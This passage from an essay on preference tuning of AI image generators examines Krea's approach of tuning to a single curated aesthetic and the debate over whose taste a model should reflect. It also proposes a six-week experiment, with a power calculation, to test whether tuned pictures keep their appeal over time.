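Choosing different raters is another way to change the judgments. On 31 July 2025, Krea released FLUX.1 Krea, a generator based on a Black Forest Labs model. Krea wanted it to avoid the waxy skin, blurred backgrounds and shine that many people associate with AI pictures.

In its post about the release, Krea argued that large and varied data help with lettering, anatomy and prompt-following, where there is a right answer. But for beauty, it wrote, it is "almost adversarial to mix different aesthetic tastes together". If one user loves fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, tuning on both tastes may produce a compromise that pleases neither user. Krea therefore collected preference data that followed one artistic direction, from annotators who knew the model's strengths and faults.

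The company has kept part of this approach. For Krea 2, it used synthetic pairs for a first round of preference tuning and then calibrated the generator with judgments collected entirely in house. Lee and colleagues also distrust automatic quality filters, which may reject a blurred picture even when the blur is an artistic choice.

Narrowing the group of judges does not by itself make their judgments last, but it may help in one way. Annotators who see a generator's pictures every day may, like other heavy users, already be tired of the pictures' recurring features. This is an inference, which Krea could test by having its annotators and some new users judge the same pairs twice, a month apart.

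The published evidence concerns immediate appeal. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the generator "opinionated" and reports that it beat earlier open models and matched the company's closed FLUX1.1 [pro] in human preference assessments. Lee and colleagues cite Krea 2's top-ten place on a public leaderboard. These results suggest that a generator tuned to a chosen taste can still appeal to many people, but they can't show that its appeal lasts longer.

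Krea also has a commercial reason to argue that an average taste is inadequate, because it sells tools to people who want distinctive pictures. In *A New Krea*, Perez and Rodriguez report more than 20 million users and a twentyfold rise in revenue in 14 months.

A more basic objection is that this method replaces the crowd's taste with a company's. A few employees would decide what millions of people see by default, and users have no vote on the artistic direction. But crowd scores also reflect the taste of particular people. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ask whose taste the LAION-Aesthetics predictor represents, since developers widely use it to select training pictures. A company that openly states its taste at least lets users look for another generator. That defence works only if there are several good generators tuned to different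 tastes and users know that they differ.

Krea now puts more weight on offering a breadth of styles. Lee and colleagues complain that many generators have converged on a narrow set of default styles, and Krea 2 lets users steer the style with reference pictures. This gives users more control than a single built-in taste would, but only if they know what they want and ask for it.

### An experiment with pictures on people's phones

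None of these methods has shown whether preference tuning improves the pictures people live with. An experiment could test this directly by putting pictures from a base model and its tuned version on people's phones for six weeks.

On the first day, every participant would vote on pairs of pictures, one from each version, and rate other pictures one at a time. The researchers would then randomly assign each person to one version, without saying which, and their phone would show them a new picture from that version every day. Participants would rate the current picture once a week. At the end, they would repeat the first day's votes and ratings, and vote on some new pairs.

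The researchers need to collect both side-by-side votes and single ratings at both times. If they compared only first-day votes with later single ratings, they could not tell whether the tuned pictures had lost appeal or side-by-side viewing had exaggerated their lead from the start. A control group should answer the same questions six weeks apart without getting any pictures on their phones, to show how much judgments change anyway.

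In one arm of the experiment, the phones would show whatever each version produced, including any repetition. In the other, the researchers would select pictures so that both versions had the same mix of subjects and were equally varied by a measure such as the Vendi score. They would need to check with new voters that this selection had not removed the tuned version's initial lead.

| Tuned version's lead | Most likely explanation |
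|---|---|
| Lasts in both arms | Votes tracked something that survives six weeks of viewing |
| Lasts with equal variety but shrinks without it | People tire of the sameness of the tuned pictures |
| Shrinks by the same amount in both arms | The appeal of the tuned pictures fades even without extra repetition |
| Is already small in single ratings on the first day | Side-by-side viewing exaggerated the difference |

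The experiment would have to be large. A 60% win rate, about what Ban and colleagues' tuned generator achieved, corresponds to a lead of 0.36 standard deviations. If each person gave one final rating and the initial lead were known exactly, detecting a fall to 0.18 would take about 490 people per version in each arm, or nearly 2,000 in all. Detecting a difference of 0.18 between the two arms would take about twice as many. Averaging several ratings from each person would reduce these numbers.

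Trained viewers would also have to study and rank a sample of the same pictures, without knowing which version made each one, because daily viewing on a phone would not test whether the pictures hold up under informed scrutiny.
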